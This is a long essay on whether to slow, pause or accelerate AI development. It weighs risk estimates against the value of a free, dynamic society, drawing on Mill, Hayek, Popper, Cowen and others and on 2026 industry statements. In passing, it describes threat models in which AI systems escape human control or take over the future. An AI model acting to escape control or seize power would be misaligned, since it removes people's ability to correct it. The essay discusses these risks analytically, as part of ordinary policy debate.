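# The Value of a Free, Dynamic Society in Decisions about the Pace of AI Development

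## Why the kind of society a policy produces is a separate question from risk

Decisions about the pace of AI development affect both the chance that AI causes a catastrophe and the sort of society people live in if it doesn't, including how freely they may speak and work, who governs them, and whether much can still change. Most of the debate over slowing or speeding AI is about the chance of catastrophe, and less of it is about the kind of society that results. A *free society* is one in which people may speak, experiment, trade and organise without permission, under laws they can change and rulers they can remove. A *dynamic society*, a term from the American writer Virginia Postrel, keeps changing through decentralised trial, competition and criticism. Postrel contrasts it with *stasis*, a social order that puts stability and central control above open-ended change.

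Suppose a government must choose between two policies, and its analysts put the chance of catastrophe over the next fifty years at 5 per cent under either. Under a testing policy, the few companies that train the most powerful AI models must pass safety tests before they go further, and everybody else carries on as before. Under a permit policy, nobody may own a fast computer without a licence, officials read what researchers write to one another, and newspapers may not describe how AI models work. New medicines and new firms become rare, because so much of the work behind them needs a permit. If risk were all that mattered, the government would have no reason to prefer one policy to the other, but hardly anyone would be indifferent between them.

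In the example, both policies carry a 5 per cent risk after the analysts have counted every effect of the society on the danger. A police state may be more dangerous because it hides its mistakes, for instance, but the 5 per cent should already include that. The preference for the testing policy remains even though the totals are equal, so the kind of society is a separate question from risk. That preference might be weak. A person could prefer the open society when the risks are equal and still give it up to avoid a tenth of a percentage point of extra risk.

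Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on this in a personal capacity, separates the risk of extinction from the value of the society that follows in a simple model of two countries racing to build *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. If your country builds it and the rival does not, there is a 50 per cent chance of human extinction and a 50 per cent chance of a world order that your country leads. If the rival gets there first, there is a 60 per cent chance of extinction and a 40 per cent chance of an order that the rival leads. If neither rushes, the chance of extinction falls to 10 per cent, and the order that follows is worth something between the other two. Carlsmith uses the model to show that such a race need not be a prisoner's dilemma, the game in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does.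 If the rival holds back, your country may well do better to hold back too, since rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk. But the choice also depends on how much you value each order. If extinction counts as zero, rushing alone is better only if your country's order is worth more than 1.8 times the in-between one (0.9 divided by 0.5), and you cannot work out whether it is from the extinction risk alone.

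### Slowdowns, pauses and the outcomes people fear

A *slowdown* is any deliberate reduction in the pace of frontier AI development (work on the most capable models), by one company or many. A *pause* is a halt to some class of AI development, imposed with the intention of lifting it later. A pause with no set end date is an *indefinite pause*. *Acceleration* is a policy of letting AI development run as fast as it can, or helping it run faster.

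People use "pause" and "slowdown" inconsistently in public. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), asked the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, adding that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, described the delay on the forum LessWrong as a pause. Both have a point, because Anthropic halted one stage of its own work until January, which is a short pause and also a slowdown. Amodei rejects a halt to the whole field.

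ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes delaying the release of models from slowing the growth of AI capabilities. If companies keep building at full speed and only hold finished models back for longer tests, capabilities grow as fast as before. Limits on *compute*, the chips and computing time used to train and run AI systems, do slow that growth, as do limits on using AI to automate AI research. The choice between these policies also affects society, because during a release delay the companies have AI that the public does not.

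Pauses also differ in how far they reach into ordinary life. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's survey of a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI dangerous, sorts the proposals into three kinds. In a surgical pause, a leading company stops just before it would build something dangerous, uses its lead over rivals to do safety research, and then resumes. One company could do this without anyone's permission. A regulatory pause lasts until the state has an agency ready to examine new models. Alexander expects such an agency to behave like the American regulators of drugs and nuclear plants, which block many useful products along with the bad ones. A total stop would require governments to hold back countries that refuse to join. They would also have to contend with cheaper chips and with *algorithmic progress*, improvements in method that give the same performance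 for less compute. Together these could eventually let people train strong AI on a laptop, and the ban would then have to cover laptops to work. Whether a pause makes a society less free therefore depends on which kind it is. People outside the industry might never notice a surgical pause, but a total stop could restrict what they do on their own computers.

*Loss of control* means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Carlsmith worries about cases in which these systems kill or disempower the whole human species. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what the future could hold. *Lasting tyranny* is an authoritarian order that people can no longer overthrow or reform. Writers often count it as an existential catastrophe because it closes off the future almost as firmly as extinction does. A dictatorship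 that falls after thirty years is not lasting tyranny, even if it does great harm.

So the risk figure may already include some of the harm that a policy does to freedom, but it leaves some out. An analyst who includes lasting tyranny in the 5 per cent, and then marks the permit policy down again because it might end in lasting tyranny, has counted the same harm twice. But the 5 per cent does not include the years of licences and opened letters, or a dictatorship that eventually falls.

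### How the character of a society enters the decision

It is important to distinguish three ways of valuing a free and dynamic society, which even careful writers confuse. First, it can be good in itself, as friendship and knowledge are. Philosophers call this *final value*. Second, it can affect the future, because a society's habits and institutions make later disasters more or less likely. This is one kind of *instrumental value*, the worth a thing has because of what it brings about. Third, it matters as the society people live in while a policy lasts, even if the policy ends on time and has no lasting effects.

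One mistake is to combine the quality of a society with the odds of survival in a single figure. Alexander, in the Astral Codex Ten survey, gives AI about a 20 per cent chance of destroying the world. If AI never comes, he thinks there is a more than 50 per cent chance that within a century "we end up dead or careening towards Venezuela". The second figure combines death with poverty and misrule, which people would survive and might recover from. It can't be compared with the first until someone estimates how much of the 50 per cent is death and how bad the rest is compared with extinction. Alexander does expect much of it to be death, from engineered pathogens. He also says that the lower figure for AI does not oblige him to support acceleration, because short, careful pauses could considerably improve the odds with AI while doing little social harm.

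Another mistake is to treat a causal claim as part of what makes freedom good. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman signed on 30 November 2026, says that competition "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power". People can value having a choice for itself. The claim that competition keeps power dispersed is a forecast, and evidence could overturn it. Evidence could also support Amodei's worry that commercial competition starts a race to the bottom on safety. If it did, competition would be more dangerous than OpenAI hopes, but people would still have the choice. A defender of open markets who has never separated the value of choice from the forecasts about safety must either deny the evidence in order to keep defending choice, or stop defending choice as soon as the safety argument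 fails.

People also confuse the conditions of a transition with the social order that comes after it. In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, thought any treaty that worked would involve some degree of global tyranny. David Manheim, who favoured a regulatory pause, replied that no arms treaty so far had led to global tyranny. Matthew Barnett warned that an indefinite pause might need increasingly harsh international pressure to sustain it. These arguments concern long, worldwide halts and don't apply to Anthropic's six-week delay, which imposes no new rule on anyone outside the company. According to Astral Codex Ten, Manheim said afterwards that he was most surprised by how misleading the terms had been, and that many opponents seemed to oppose something other than what supporters had in mind.

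The same confusion can occur in reverse. People have to live under the permit policy even if an official promises to lift it after ten years, and some of them will die before it ends. The official may still speak as though those years do no harm because a free society will return afterward.

Who sets the pace also matters. A law and an agreement among chief executives could slow development to the same speed and end on the same day. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he proposed to slow it. Voters can remove a legislature but not the head of Anthropic, and by the definition of a free society that difference counts even if he would choose exactly the pace the legislature would have chosen.

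### Why pace became a political question in late 2026

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He sees the work from inside, but he also has a commercial interest in it. Outsiders could more easily judge a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November. This conjecture about the prime numbers had been open since 1859. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reported that the proof had spooked many in the industry. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, wrote that it seemed to show that AI can make scientific discoveries on its own. That may go too far, because the blogger Zvi, in *AI #196*, credits the proof to Anthropic's model Claude together with the mathematician Levent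 Alpoge.

Then, on 30 November, both leading companies asked for limits. Lotz (2026) reported the six-week delay in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, along with a new rule that Anthropic must wait 14 days before using any model that advances the frontier to help improve later ones. Altman called for limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more," he wrote in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

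Governments had been less keen. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September call to slow down, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's AI. But by the end of November, Lotz found that calls for new restrictions were growing in Washington.

Some people in this debate had begun to ask directly what kind of society AI policy should produce. OpenAI wrote of "deliberate choices about the kind of world we want to build". In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) warned that governments would set much of their AI policy during a series of emergencies and think less about where things are heading. In December, Zvi discussed the dispute over "handoverism", the idea of giving the future over to AI, in *AI #197*. He opposes it even if the superintelligence does what its makers intended.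 If such a system ruled kindly and permanently, it would kill nobody, but nobody could remove it from power. That world would score perfectly on an estimate of extinction risk, yet it would not be a free society.

People who take seriously the kind of society a policy produces hold four positions on the pace of AI development. Some want to keep development fast because they think growth and open-ended discovery are a large part of what makes a society worth having. Some oppose a long pause in particular because they expect enforcing it would take an authoritarian state, perhaps a worldwide one. Others want to slow down to protect freedom, before AI systems or the few people who own them hold more power than the public can take back. The rest would manage the danger without central control, by spreading protective technology and keeping power widely distributed.

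Manheim concluded from the 2023 debate that the disagreement was almost entirely about predictions rather than values. Much of the disagreement among these four positions seems similar, since people in every camp say they want a free society but differ over which policy would lose it. But forecasts will not settle a disagreement with someone who accepts that a slowdown would make catastrophe less likely and still opposes it because of the society it would produce.

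## Why freedom and open-ended change might be worth having

Anyone who would accept a greater risk of catastrophe to keep society free and changing should be able to explain why such a society is valuable. Writers have mostly given two kinds of answer. Some think that choosing, experimenting and discovering are part of a good life, so a society that prevents them is worse even if it is safe and rich. Others think that nobody knows in advance which ideas will turn out well, so people must be free to try them. Many defenders of open societies rely on both answers without noticing that one can apply where the other doesn't.

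### Choosing and discovering as part of a good life

In *On Liberty*, the English philosopher John Stuart Mill (1859) complained that most people saw no intrinsic worth in individuality, by which he meant developing your own character, tastes and plan of life instead of taking them from custom. Mill was a utilitarian, who judged actions by the happiness they produce, but he considered individuality a part of happiness as well as a means to it. His reason was that people exercise judgement, observation and self-control only when they make choices. A man who always follows custom gets no practice, so these abilities weaken. Mill admitted that someone might steer him into a good life anyway, but thought he would be worth less as a human being.

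Mill imagines machines in human form that build houses, fight battles, try court cases and even say prayers. He thinks it would still be a considerable loss to exchange even the ordinary people of his day for them. He also thinks a person with reasonable common sense should arrange his life in his own way, even if somebody else could design a better one, "because it is his own mode".

Society should therefore allow what Mill calls "experiments of living", but people must make them at their own risk. Society may stop an act that harms others without good cause, so Mill's defence of experiment does not cover trials that put strangers in danger. For example, a woman may give up her savings to join a commune, but she may not keep gunpowder in a terraced house.

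Edmund Phelps, the 2006 Nobel laureate in economics, extends a similar idea from private life to work. In *Mass Flourishing*, Phelps (2013) argued that the economies of Britain and America from about 1820 gave ordinary people a new chance to work on fresh problems and try out their own ideas. Wages rose too, but other countries could raise theirs by trading and copying technology, while they could not import the experience of inventing things. Phelps told a New York audience that "growth is not the point", and that he valued new products because they were exciting, not because they raised incomes.

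Phelps tested this on 18 rich countries. He measured what he calls modern values by how many people said in surveys that they wanted interesting jobs with initiative, change and challenge, and flourishing by how many were satisfied with their jobs. The six countries where job satisfaction was widespread were all above average in modern values. This is weak support, because the sample is small and the comparison does not show whether the satisfied workers ever invented anything. Job satisfaction could also lead to modern values instead of resulting from them, since people with pleasant, secure jobs are freer to ask for interesting ones.

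When a listener asked what non-innovators get out of innovation, Phelps answered that they enjoy the excitement of working at a company that is trying something risky, even if the company may go bust. That may be true of a young engineer, but a 55-year-old machinist with a mortgage could reasonably see it differently. The excitement also doesn't help people who never work at such a company and only lose their jobs because of one.

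### The argument from ignorance

The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), based his case for freedom chiefly on how little anyone knows. Each person knows things that nobody else does, such as which machine in a workshop sticks or what the customers on one street will buy. No planner can collect all of this knowledge, partly because people can't put much of it into words. Nobody can predict who will find a better method either, which is why many people must be free to try and others must be free to copy whoever succeeds. A freedom that only one person in a million uses may do more for everybody than one that everybody uses. Freedom must also include uses that most people dislike, because nobody can tell beforehand which uses will be valuable.

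Hayek asks what would happen if people could act only on what experts agreed was the best available knowledge. Nobody would waste money on foolish ventures, and in time people might be able to predict the results of everything they did. He thinks such a civilisation could stop advancing even with plenty left to discover, because nothing would happen that taught people anything new.

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher, gave more weight to correcting mistakes. He wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) in response to the rise of fascism and the Second World War, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. In it he opposed redesigning a whole society from a blueprint and favoured what he called piecemeal social engineering, small reforms whose effects people can check and reverse. If a city raises its bus fares, it can see who stops riding and lower the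 fares again. If it changes fares, routes, roads and wages all at once, nobody can tell which change caused the harm. Popper wanted reformers "to look out for our mistakes", a line Cornelissen (2014) quotes at the start of a chapter on the idea in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*. He thought about democracy in much the same way, caring less about who ought to rule than about whether people could remove bad rulers without bloodshed.

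Popper traced the quarrel back to Athens. According to *The Open Society*, a UCL Press chapter on his book, he admired Socrates for believing that you must admit your ignorance before you can hope to become wise. He accused Plato, who came to fear all social change, of betraying Socrates.

The physicist David Deutsch applied a similar argument to whole civilisations in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). A static society, in his sense, changes too slowly for its members to notice, because it discourages them from criticising inherited ideas. In a dynamic society, ideas survive by standing up to criticism. Deutsch argues that a static society is unsafe because it will sooner or later meet a problem its ancestors never faced, such as a drought or a new disease, and its members will have lost the habit of inventing solutions.

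These writers differ in emphasis, but their shared argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody knows in advance which ideas, methods and aims will prove good, or who will find them.
2. People find out by trying things and criticising the results, using knowledge that no central authority could gather.
3. When a trial goes badly, enough people survive to notice the mistake and correct it.
4. Over many trials, people gain more from the successes than they lose from the failures.

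Therefore, a society should leave people free to experiment and criticise, even where the authorities expect no good to come of it.

On the fourth premise, Hayek promises only "a high probability of a net gain on balance", and he accepts that even the majority may suffer a serious failure or relapse. He mostly takes the third premise for granted.

He makes a stronger claim when he writes that if people were omniscient there would be little case for liberty. Econlib (2017) objects that the case would stay strong even if everybody knew all their future wants and exactly how they would use their freedom. After all, a ruler who knows what you want can still refuse to give it to you. A follower of Mill could add that knowing which choice is best is different from making it yourself.

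Hayek also seems to value progress for its own sake, which his argument from ignorance can't justify. In his third chapter he calls progress "movement for movement's sake" and says that people enjoy their intelligence in the process of learning. He doubts that anyone could say whether people are happier than they would have been if progress had stopped a thousand years ago, and he thinks the answer doesn't matter. Someone who would rather be comfortable than learn new things could accept everything he says about dispersed knowledge and still reject this view. Hayek also borrows a more practical argument from Adam Smith. In an economy that isn't growing, about as many people become worse off as better off, so most people's lives can improve only if the whole economy grows fairly fast.

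In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described a framework that people could accept even if they disagree about what a good life is. People may found, join or leave communities as they choose, but no community may force its way of life on outsiders. A community may be strict with its own members, for example by banning money or requiring daily prayer. Nozick thought people differ too much for one society to suit them all, and that nobody knows enough to design the best one. He thought people would find better communities by leaving worse ones.

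Nozick's framework protects freedom more than dynamism. If every community decided to live like the Amish, he would have no grounds to object. The framework also works badly when one community's experiment affects others. A village can let its neighbours eat what they like, but if they build a nuclear reactor upwind, an accident could harm the village too.

### Dynamism and stasis

Virginia Postrel gave this outlook its present name in *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998). Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, brought the book into the debate over AI in *We’re Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025).

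Postrel thought the contrast between dynamism and stasis explained some American political debates of the 1990s better than the contrast between left and right did. As Toner recounts, the opponents of free trade included people on the right who worried about national sovereignty and people on the left who worried about social justice. Some opponents of immigration feared population growth and others disliked foreigners. These allies disagreed about what society should look like, but each wanted someone to settle it in advance. When one critic of global capitalism worried that nobody was at the wheel, Postrel asked whom we would really want there.

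In *Why I am Not a Conservative*, Hayek observed that when most reformers want to restrict freedom, people who cherish it spend their energy opposing them, often alongside people who habitually resist change. This alliance is likely to break down when a new invention threatens an old way of life.

Postrel accepts rules, provided they are general and leave people room to compete and criticise. But her two categories, dynamist and stasist, are too coarse for some cases. Someone might want to ban the engineering of smallpox and require no permits for anything else. Calling her a stasist groups her with an official who would license hairdressers. We also can't judge from the label whether her ban is wise, which depends largely on whether people could recover from a mistake with smallpox.

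### Errors that nobody can correct

Trial and error works only if failures are small and separate enough that somebody survives them. Suppose a hundred villages each choose their own wheat. If one village's variety fails, that village can buy grain from its neighbours, and the other ninety-nine learn not to plant that variety. If all hundred plant the same variety in the same year and it fails, no village has grain to sell, and perhaps nobody survives to learn from the failure.

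The argument from ignorance does not support a trial whose failure would be final, because the third premise is false for such a trial. Even small risks of this kind add up. If each trial has a probability *p* of ending everything, and the trials are independent, the chance of surviving *n* of them is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a thousand trials and a one-in-a-thousand risk in each, that is about 37 per cent. The fourth premise also fails, because the gains from 999 good trials are no use to people killed by the last one. A long record of success is less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would survive a final failure to observe it.

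It is hard to know whether such trials exist. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology* (2024), Michael Nielsen, a physicist by training, worries about "recipes for ruin", which are simple, cheap instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. His hypothetical examples include antimatter bombs and deadly pandemics that are easy to make. He thinks science will probably find such recipes one day if it continues as it does now, and that superintelligence would lead to them sooner.

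He admits that this belief rests largely on intuition, and that people with different training have different intuitions. There is also some evidence against it. Nielsen points out that technology has given individuals far more power over the past four centuries, yet violence has declined, and one common explanation is that people got better at cooperating and built better institutions. But experts can also miss a danger completely. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the American navy's weapons well, was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off. Hayek's argument that nobody can predict which ideas will be useful also implies that nobody can be sure of predicting which will be ruinous.

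Some discoveries are less dangerous if other discoveries come first. Nielsen gives the example of long-range missiles, which would threaten a country less if it already had an effective missile shield. The order of inventions therefore matters as well as their number. But he also thinks some discoveries may be impossible to defend against, in which case the only protection would be not to pursue that branch of science. He wants a "wise" optimism that takes such risks seriously and works to overcome them. He compares people who deny the risks to a cancer patient who decides to be optimistic and carries on as if nothing were wrong.

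Much of the argument from ignorance still holds. Most trials are nothing like a recipe for ruin, and a failed restaurant or a bad school timetable does no lasting harm to the world. The people who write restrictions are ignorant too. They might ban research that would have produced a vaccine, so they need critics who are free to tell them. If Deutsch is right, a society that stops discovering things remains exposed to dangers it did not create. A mistaken restriction can also be impossible to correct if enforcing it creates an authority that nobody can remove.

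So the case for leaving people free to experiment is strongest when they can undo their mistakes. Hayek would worry about how officials might use an exception for irreversible mistakes. He wrote that freedom granted only when its effects are known to be good is not freedom, and a nervous official can imagine almost any invention ending in disaster. It seems fair to ask anyone who wants an exception to give a specific reason to think the failure would be irreversible. But with superintelligence, it may be hard to give that reason in time. Nielsen notes that any route to disaster people can now describe in detail did not take superhuman intelligence to find, so the worst dangers may be ones nobody can give evidence for.

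Very fast change can also undermine trial and error, even when nobody dies as a result. People need time to see what one change has done before the next arrives. If a new technology makes a law obsolete before the first case under it reaches a court, nobody learns whether the law was any good. People will also hesitate to sign a ten-year contract if they expect the business to be unrecognisable within two years. So a dynamic society may need to keep some of its rules stable while other things change.

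### The value of things that already exist

G. A. Cohen, an Oxford philosopher who was mostly on the left, defended a kind of conservatism in his late essay "Rescuing Conservatism". He argued that when a valuable thing exists, we have a reason to keep it that goes beyond wanting as much value in the world as possible. Suppose a town could replace its medieval church with a slightly better one. Someone who cared only about the total amount of value should support this. Cohen would say the town still loses something, because it has treated the church as a mere container for value that another building could hold just as well. People also value things because of a personal connection to them; a woman may, for example, value her grandmother's ring more than a finer one in a shop. Cohen accepted that other considerations can outweigh these reasons, and he did not think injustice should be preserved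 because it is old.

Hayek discusses a case that fits Cohen's argument well, that of peasants in Europe's remote mountain valleys who cherished ways of life that industry was destroying. He concedes that progress can be "sheer tragedy" for some people, but replies that these peasants owed their way of life to earlier innovators who had forced it on others, and that nomads had probably complained about enclosed fields. That may be so, but it doesn't answer Cohen, because a way of life can be worth keeping even if it displaced an earlier one.

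If Cohen is right, destroying something good is a loss even when something better replaces it. That counts in favour of a slower pace. But it does little to justify a government closing newspapers to keep society stable, since a free press is also a valuable thing that already exists. A free society also lets people conserve much of what they love. A trust can buy a church to preserve it, and monks can keep following a rule from the sixth century. It is harder to conserve something that only a whole community can keep up, such as a language. If all the young people switch to another language, a few enthusiasts cannot keep the old one in everyday use.

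### Change that people undergo but do not steer

Hayek says that progress is "an involuntary affair" for most people. It brings them much that they want but also forces changes on them that they don't want. He thinks that if the majority could vote on everything progress involves, they would probably stop it. This is an awkward admission for a defender of freedom, because people in a free society can change their laws and might pass one to slow things down. Such a law would take some freedom from those who wanted to go ahead, and it would make society less dynamic. But citizens could still repeal it and remove the people who passed it.

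Mill did not value change as such. He thought Europe in his day was happy to change "provided all change together". Fashions in clothes, for example, might change once or twice a year, but everyone still had to dress alike. Phelps thinks the special rewards of a dynamic economy come from what people do themselves. A builder whose wages rise because other people invented better machines gets richer, but he does not prosper in the sense Phelps cares about most. On either view, change that people merely undergo has little final value, though it may bring them cheaper food or a cure for a disease.

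The argument from ignorance is different, because it does not require most people to take part. Hayek writes that he benefits mainly from other people's freedom, and that even unfree societies gain from what free ones discover. But somebody has to judge whether a new thing is an improvement, and in his account people do this by buying it, copying it or leaving it alone. If most farmers switch to a new plough, that is evidence that it is better when they could have kept their old ones, but not when their landlord ordered them to switch.

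Toner makes human agency a core part of dynamism. She doubts that Postrel would celebrate a world in which wealthy corporations create and compete while most people cannot take part. By the same reasoning, she says, a lively economy run by AI systems would not be truly dynamic if humans were dead or powerless. This narrows the meaning of the word, but Mill and Phelps give good reasons for doing so. Such an economy could produce new things much faster than the nineteenth century did, but people would not have chosen them or had the pleasure of working them out. Someone who values novelty regardless of who creates it or is left to see it would need a different argument from theirs.

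## The case for keeping AI development fast

In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the economist Tyler Cowen applied the argument from ignorance to AI in a blog essay called "Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history". The Free Press reprinted it that May as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen 2023). The essay begins with two conditions that most living Americans have always known: their country dominated much of the world and kept them fairly safe, and no new technology radically changed life. Cowen expects AI to bring radical change and thinks American dominance and safety are already under strain. He calls the two conditions together "stasis", using the word more loosely than Postrel does, since no authority imposed the calm he describes.

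Cowen then argues that nobody can foresee what comes next. Nobody in Gutenberg's time knew that the printing press would help bring about the scientific revolution and also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Cowen would still choose the press if he could run history again. Because the future is so hard to predict, he recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, which means treating every specific scenario, including human extinction, as unlikely. He suspects that people talk themselves into expecting doom because destruction is easier to describe than how the parts of a complicated future would fit together. He does support work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, and has funded some of it.

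He anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answers that the period of calm is ending anyway, so people can't avoid upheaval. They can only ask whether they will get something in return, and he argues that AI offers cheap intelligence, help with other existential risks and a longer period of American leadership. If America waits, he expects China to go first.

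Then he asks what kind of civilization "turns away from the challenge of dealing with more. . . intelligence", and wonders whether a society with so little confidence might perish with or without AI. The last remark is a forecast and belongs in the estimate of risk. But his question also contains a judgement about character, which would stand even if the forecast were wrong.

Suppose two countries are equally rich and face the same chance of catastrophe. In one, people build and use stronger AI as they learn how. In the other, the government has closed whole areas of biology and mathematics because progress there would need more capable AI than it allows. Children in the second country grow up thinking that a good citizen leaves some questions alone. Mill and Deutsch would expect them to get worse at thinking for themselves. Someone could therefore prefer the first country without believing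 that it is safer or will become richer. This seems to be the best version of Cowen's point, though he doesn't separate it from his forecasts.

### Growth as a moral aim

In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), Cowen had already explained why he cares so much about progress. He argues that a society should maximise its sustainable rate of economic growth, as long as it respects a set of nearly absolute human rights. He defines growth as an increase in Wealth Plus, his term for national income plus leisure, unpaid work at home and the state of the environment. He also thinks a person's welfare matters just as much if she lives two centuries from now.

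Cowen's argument depends mostly on compounding. He calculates that if American growth had been one percentage point lower each year from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans were. Over 120 years, an extra percentage point of annual growth makes incomes about 3.3 times as high (1.01<sup>120</sup>). Since richer people tend to be healthier and to have more time for art, study and their families, Cowen thinks people who disagree about the good life can still agree on growth.

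This is a case for growth's instrumental value, and it applies only to sustainable growth. In *Stubborn Attachments*, Cowen says that a society should also ask how to make its civilization more stable, because growth that ends in ruin stops compounding. So the book alone doesn't justify building superintelligence quickly. A reader who thought superintelligence had a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone could accept everything in the book and still favour a pause. To reach Cowen's conclusion, she would also have to accept the essay's claim that extinction is only a distant possibility.

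### What the replies leave standing

Scott Alexander attacked that claim in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that something will be fine because nobody knows how it will go. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, nobody would know what it would do, but that would be no reason to relax. You could list a hundred things the aliens might want, such as uranium or converts, but this wouldn't reduce the chance that they kill everyone to 1 per cent, because the possibilities aren't equally likely.

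Past experience doesn't settle the matter either. Alexander notes that none of a hundred or so major inventions has wiped out humanity, which suggests that AI is safe. But he also counts about a dozen times when a cleverer species succeeded an earlier human or prehuman one, and each time the earlier species died out. Choosing between these comparisons requires an argument, and Alexander says Cowen hasn't given one. Alexander put the risk at 33 per cent at the time, and gave a lower estimate later that year.

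The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to the essay line by line in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk*. He denies that his fear of AI depends on a long chain of specific predictions. If people create something that is smarter and faster than they are, can copy itself and pursues goals, he expects it to take control of the future by default, whatever the details. He thinks people in the past could have made similarly broad predictions, such as that humans who mastered fire would come to dominate the Earth. If everybody had to fly on the plane eventually, he would spend the time until then on air safety.

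Alexander and Mowshowitz are right that uncertainty doesn't make AI safe. But it doesn't favour a slowdown either, because if nobody can predict the effects of AI, nobody can predict the effects of thirty years without it. Radical agnosticism therefore leaves the choice open, and Cowen must rely on his other reasons, which are the benefits, the rivalry with China and the question about civilization.

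Alexander does not address that question. Mowshowitz answers that a civilization which turns away from AI would be "the kind of civilization that wants to survive". He would gladly make people or their children more intelligent, but he objects to building alien minds that nobody knows how to control. This is a good answer for someone who shares his view of the danger, because it isn't cowardly to retreat from a serious threat. It is much less convincing to someone who puts the risk at one in ten thousand. A society that gave up AI over a risk that small would look timid, and Mowshowitz doesn't show otherwise.

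Mowshowitz also agrees with Cowen about nearly everything else. He wants fewer restrictions on housing, clean energy and new medicines, and he considered the direct risks of GPT-4 acceptable. In *The Dial of Progress*, written a few months later, he guesses that Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen argue as they do because they think public debate has only one dial, which turns all progress up or down. On this theory, any warning about AI also turns the dial down for houses and power stations. Mowshowitz says that if there were only one dial, he would turn it up, partly because people in a prosperous and hopeful society would make better decisions about AI.

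That is a critic's guess about other people's motives, but it helps explain why a supporter of progress might oppose even a narrow restriction. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought people could take two approaches at once. During the pandemic, some officials sped up vaccines while people took voluntary precautions, instead of choosing between endless lockdown and doing nothing. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Aschenbrenner proposed a similar crash programme for alignment.

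### Innovation without permission

Cowen also has a political objection to slowing down. According to the host's summary of the podcast, which Cowen posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he thinks people worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a danger that is far from certain. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst now at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, had already proposed a rule for legislators that reflects a similar attitude. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argued that people should be free by default to try new technologies and business models, and that anyone who wants to stop them must make a compelling case that serious harm will follow.

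Under this rule, a company that writes a program to read X-rays may sell it without waiting for an agency to approve programs of that type. If the program misses tumours, patients can sue and hospitals can stop buying it, and the government can prosecute the company if it lied about the results. Thierer opposes the precautionary principle, which would make the company prove its program safe first. He warns that if governments base policy on the worst cases they can imagine, the best cases will never happen. His favourite evidence is the internet, which the Clinton administration left mostly to private companies in the 1990s. American internet firms soon outgrew European ones, which supports him somewhat, although the American firms also had more venture capital and a huge home market with one language.

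Thierer's rule has an exception for harm that is immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. The argument from ignorance requires a similar exception, but the word "immediate" makes Thierer's version hard to apply to superintelligence. If such a system could escape control within days, regulators might have no evidence of immediate harm until it was too late to act.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* replies with a Hayekian argument that markets also predict scarcity and steer resources, and have produced great wealth without a catastrophe even though no individual fully understands or controls them. This is a fair warning against assuming that anything nobody fully understands must be dangerous. But a market consists of people who need food, obey laws and can go to prison, and an AI system may have none of those limits.

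Andreessen, whose firm a16z invests in AI companies, goes further than Thierer. In "Why AI Will Save the World" (2023), he wrote that companies should build AI as fast and aggressively as they can, that government should not protect the big ones from competition, and that anyone should be free to share open-source models. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published that October, he wrote that societies grow or die, and he listed Hayek, Deutsch and Postrel among his patron saints. He also called it a form of murder to prevent AI that would have saved lives. By that standard, though, a regulator who delays a drug to check for birth defects commits murder whenever the drug turns out to be good. In *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024), which records an event where Andreessen spoke with Cowen, a16z claimed that people can have the better economy and safer world they want only if America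 leads.

These ideas have since become close to official policy in Washington. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The newsletter Nonzero complained in *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* that accelerationists controlled AI policy. Amodei made the point more mildly in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that as of 2025–2026 AI's opportunities, rather than its risks, drove many political decisions. In keeping with this, President Trump refused in September 2026 to slow down.

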